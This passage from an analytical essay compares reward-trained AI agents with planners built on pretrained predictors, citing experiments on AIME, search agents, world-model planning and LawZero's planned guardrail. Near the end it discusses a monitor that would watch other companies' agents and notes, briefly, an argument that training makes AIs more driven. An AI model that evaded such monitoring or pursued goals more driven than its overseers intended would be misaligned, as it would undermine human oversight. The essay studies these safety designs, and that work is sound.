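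One of these choices was the first word. The reward-trained model tended to begin with "Alright", and making the pretrained model do the same was enough alone to recover 35% of the gain. The reward-trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the pretrained model to write "Wait" at typical places cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The pretrained model's confidence helps locate the important choices, but not determine which token to write there.

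This supports the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability and reward training adds a little more. That small addition still nearly doubled accuracy on AIME. A designer who wants to avoid reward would have to find those few choices another way, such as by predicting which continuation leads to a correct solution. The mixed system doesn't do this, because it queries the reward-trained model at every token.

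### Questions that take several searches

Mathematics problems contain all the information needed to solve them, but an agent often has to find one fact before it knows what to look for next. For example, to answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", it must first find the director's name. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward training helps more with such questions than with mathematics problems.

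The experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, so none of the versions tested was purely pretrained. One version was trained on reward using 200 practice problems, and another was trained to imitate expert searches on the same problems. The starting model and both trained versions then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-step questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The starting model solved 77 questions at least once, the reward-trained version 81 and the imitation-trained version 73.

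The researchers have only weak evidence for their conclusion that reward training taught the agent new capabilities. The reward-trained version solved five questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on one that the starting model did solve. If a coin toss decided each of these six differences, reward training would lead by at least this much 11% of the time. The evidence that it does better than imitation is stronger. The two differed on ten questions and reward training did better on nine, a lead that coin tosses would match or exceed only about 1% of the time.

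Imitation is a form of prediction, so this result is evidence against building an agent by predicting what an expert would do next. It provides little evidence about planners that predict the results of their own searches, because the study did not include one.

### Planning with forecasts of what happens next

In 2023, Hao and colleagues tested a planner of that kind in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. One language model proposed actions and predicted the result of each, and a search program compared sequences of actions. On block-stacking puzzles, LLaMA-33B, a purely pretrained model, used this search and succeeded about a third more often than GPT-4, a much stronger reward-trained model that reasoned step by step without it. But block stacking follows a few exact rules, so predicting the next situation is far easier than in a clinic or a town. Later planners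 that simulate websites have often used chat models such as GPT-4o, so their results don't isolate what pretraining contributes.

The decoupled predictor of Mo and colleagues, which uses past cases to pick the most probable answer, goes further in separating prediction from language. It used the same predictor, LimiX-2, for every benchmark. LimiX-2 was pretrained on structured data to make predictions from examples, but the language models that turned each case into numbers were chat models, which have had more than pretraining. With up to 512 past cases on eight of the tasks, accuracy was 80.4%. It fell to 64.0% when the researchers removed the language models' contribution, so the complete system still depends heavily on them.

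The comparison also somewhat overstates the predictor's advantage, because three of the four language models answered worse with past examples in the prompt than with none. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.5% without examples and 41.9% with them, so the predictor's 77.6% is a smaller improvement over the first figure. However, in a timing test on five tasks, the predictor used about a fifth of the computing time that prompting did with the same examples.

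The predictor also did better than direct prompting when most past cases had the same answer. In one test, the systems had to spot mistakes in reasoning about moved objects, after seeing records in which 77% of the steps were correct. The predictor caught 93 of 104 mistakes, while direct prompting caught 42. But on a task about matching brackets, with records that were 95% correct, the predictor caught only 21% of the mistakes, against 7% for prompting, and the harms a guardrail has to recognise are much rarer than these mistakes.

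None of these benchmarks requires the system to carry out a task. The paper tests choosing actions by their predicted results only in a small example in its appendix. The example has four situations and two actions, with past records of which action was taken and whether it succeeded. The best choices succeed 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for always taking the same action. With 64 records, the predictor had 2.6 fewer successes per 100 decisions than an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data. With 256 records, it made the same choices as the ideal reasoner.

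The inputs in this example were plain numbers, so the system used no chat model and no part of it had learned from reward. This makes the example a clean but very small demonstration of the method. The recorded actions were also random, which avoided the confounding that caused the hospital program's errors.

### Does reward training make a model a worse predictor?

If reward training made a model's predictions worse, developers would have a practical reason, in addition to safety, to keep a separate predictor. In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Li and colleagues found that chat models trained on human feedback were worse at predicting the next words of ordinary documents than the base models they were built from. They suggested that chat models plan their answers around phrases that recur across different answers to the same prompt. This would keep long answers coherent but leave too little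 probability for texts that develop differently.

Reward training similarly reduced variety in the newer AIME experiment. In 16 responses to a problem, the pretrained model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings, and the reward-trained version wrote 3.2. The number of different final answers fell less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model can be accurate without losing this much variety. Their mixture of the two models averaged 9.7 openings and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained version.

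A narrower range of outputs is a disadvantage when a scaffold samples possible futures to estimate how likely each is. It may also weaken methods that compare many answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that samples from sharpened models can consistently agree on a wrong answer. Power sampling also sharpens the output distribution, so a system can lose variety without any reward training.

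But predicting how a text continues is different from judging whether a claim is true. The chat models in Potash's tests, described earlier, gave fairly consistent probabilities when asked for them in words. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, the model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after reward training on searches. None of these tests measured forecasts of an action's effects, so the trade-off remains unproven for the predictions that would matter most to a planner.

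### Where extra attempts stop helping

All the favourable results for pretrained models come from short tasks. Answering a mathematics question takes minutes, costs little and harms nobody if the answer is wrong, so a program can make 256 attempts and keep the best. A company's product launch or a clinic's database migration can't be repeated until one attempt succeeds.

On a long task, a scaffold has to replace real attempts with predicted ones, and small errors add up. If the predictor picks an acceptable action 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes. But an agent trained by acting practices such repairs, while an archive of expert work contains few of them because experts rarely make those mistakes.

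Gwern's point about exploration is also strongest here. If nobody has found a good way to do something, a predictor can only extrapolate from other cases. A scaffold could run experiments and add the results to the next archive, but it would learn more slowly than an agent trained after every batch of attempts. None of the studies here compares the two approaches on work that would take a person several days.

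### Cost and competition

Bengio is more optimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI is close to current designs, can use the same raw text and training tools, and wouldn't take a decade to develop. He expects the agent's computing costs to match those of the leading models. Wiblin says Bengio thinks such agents might be more capable, because their reasoning would be better, or at least easier to explain.

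Even if a scaffolded prediction model and a reward-trained policy took similar amounts of compute to train, the scaffold could take much more to run. It can need thousands of queries for one decision, whereas a trained policy can propose an action in one pass. Running the queries in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total compute. Training a fast network to copy the scaffold's choices would reduce both, but it would reintroduce selection for results.

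Other critics accept that a predictor might know as much as an agent but doubt that it could achieve as much. A company that uses AI for every job from research to sales can act on each new idea immediately, while a rival that only gets excellent advice from its AI must wait for people to carry it out. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI companies are building agents because customers want them and it makes business sense. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their makers want this.

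In theory, Bengio's planned agent avoids the first objection because it wouldn't have to wait for people. Whether it could match a reward-trained agent depends on how well one network can learn to choose actions without the trial and error used in reward training. The sampling experiments suggest that it could come fairly close on short problems with checkable answers, but they give no reason to expect the same on long problems.

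### What LawZero has built

LawZero has not yet shown a working predictor or agent. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, a small fraction of what the largest AI companies spend.

The first planned product is the guardrail, which would monitor other companies' agents, such as Claude and Gemini. This is a sensible place to start because the monitored agent does the acting, so the predictor doesn't have to compete with it. The guardrail would still have to be fast enough that companies don't switch it off, and accurate about harms that are rare in its data. Success would be good evidence for the predictor, but it wouldn't show that an agent built on the predictor can do the same work as one trained on reward.
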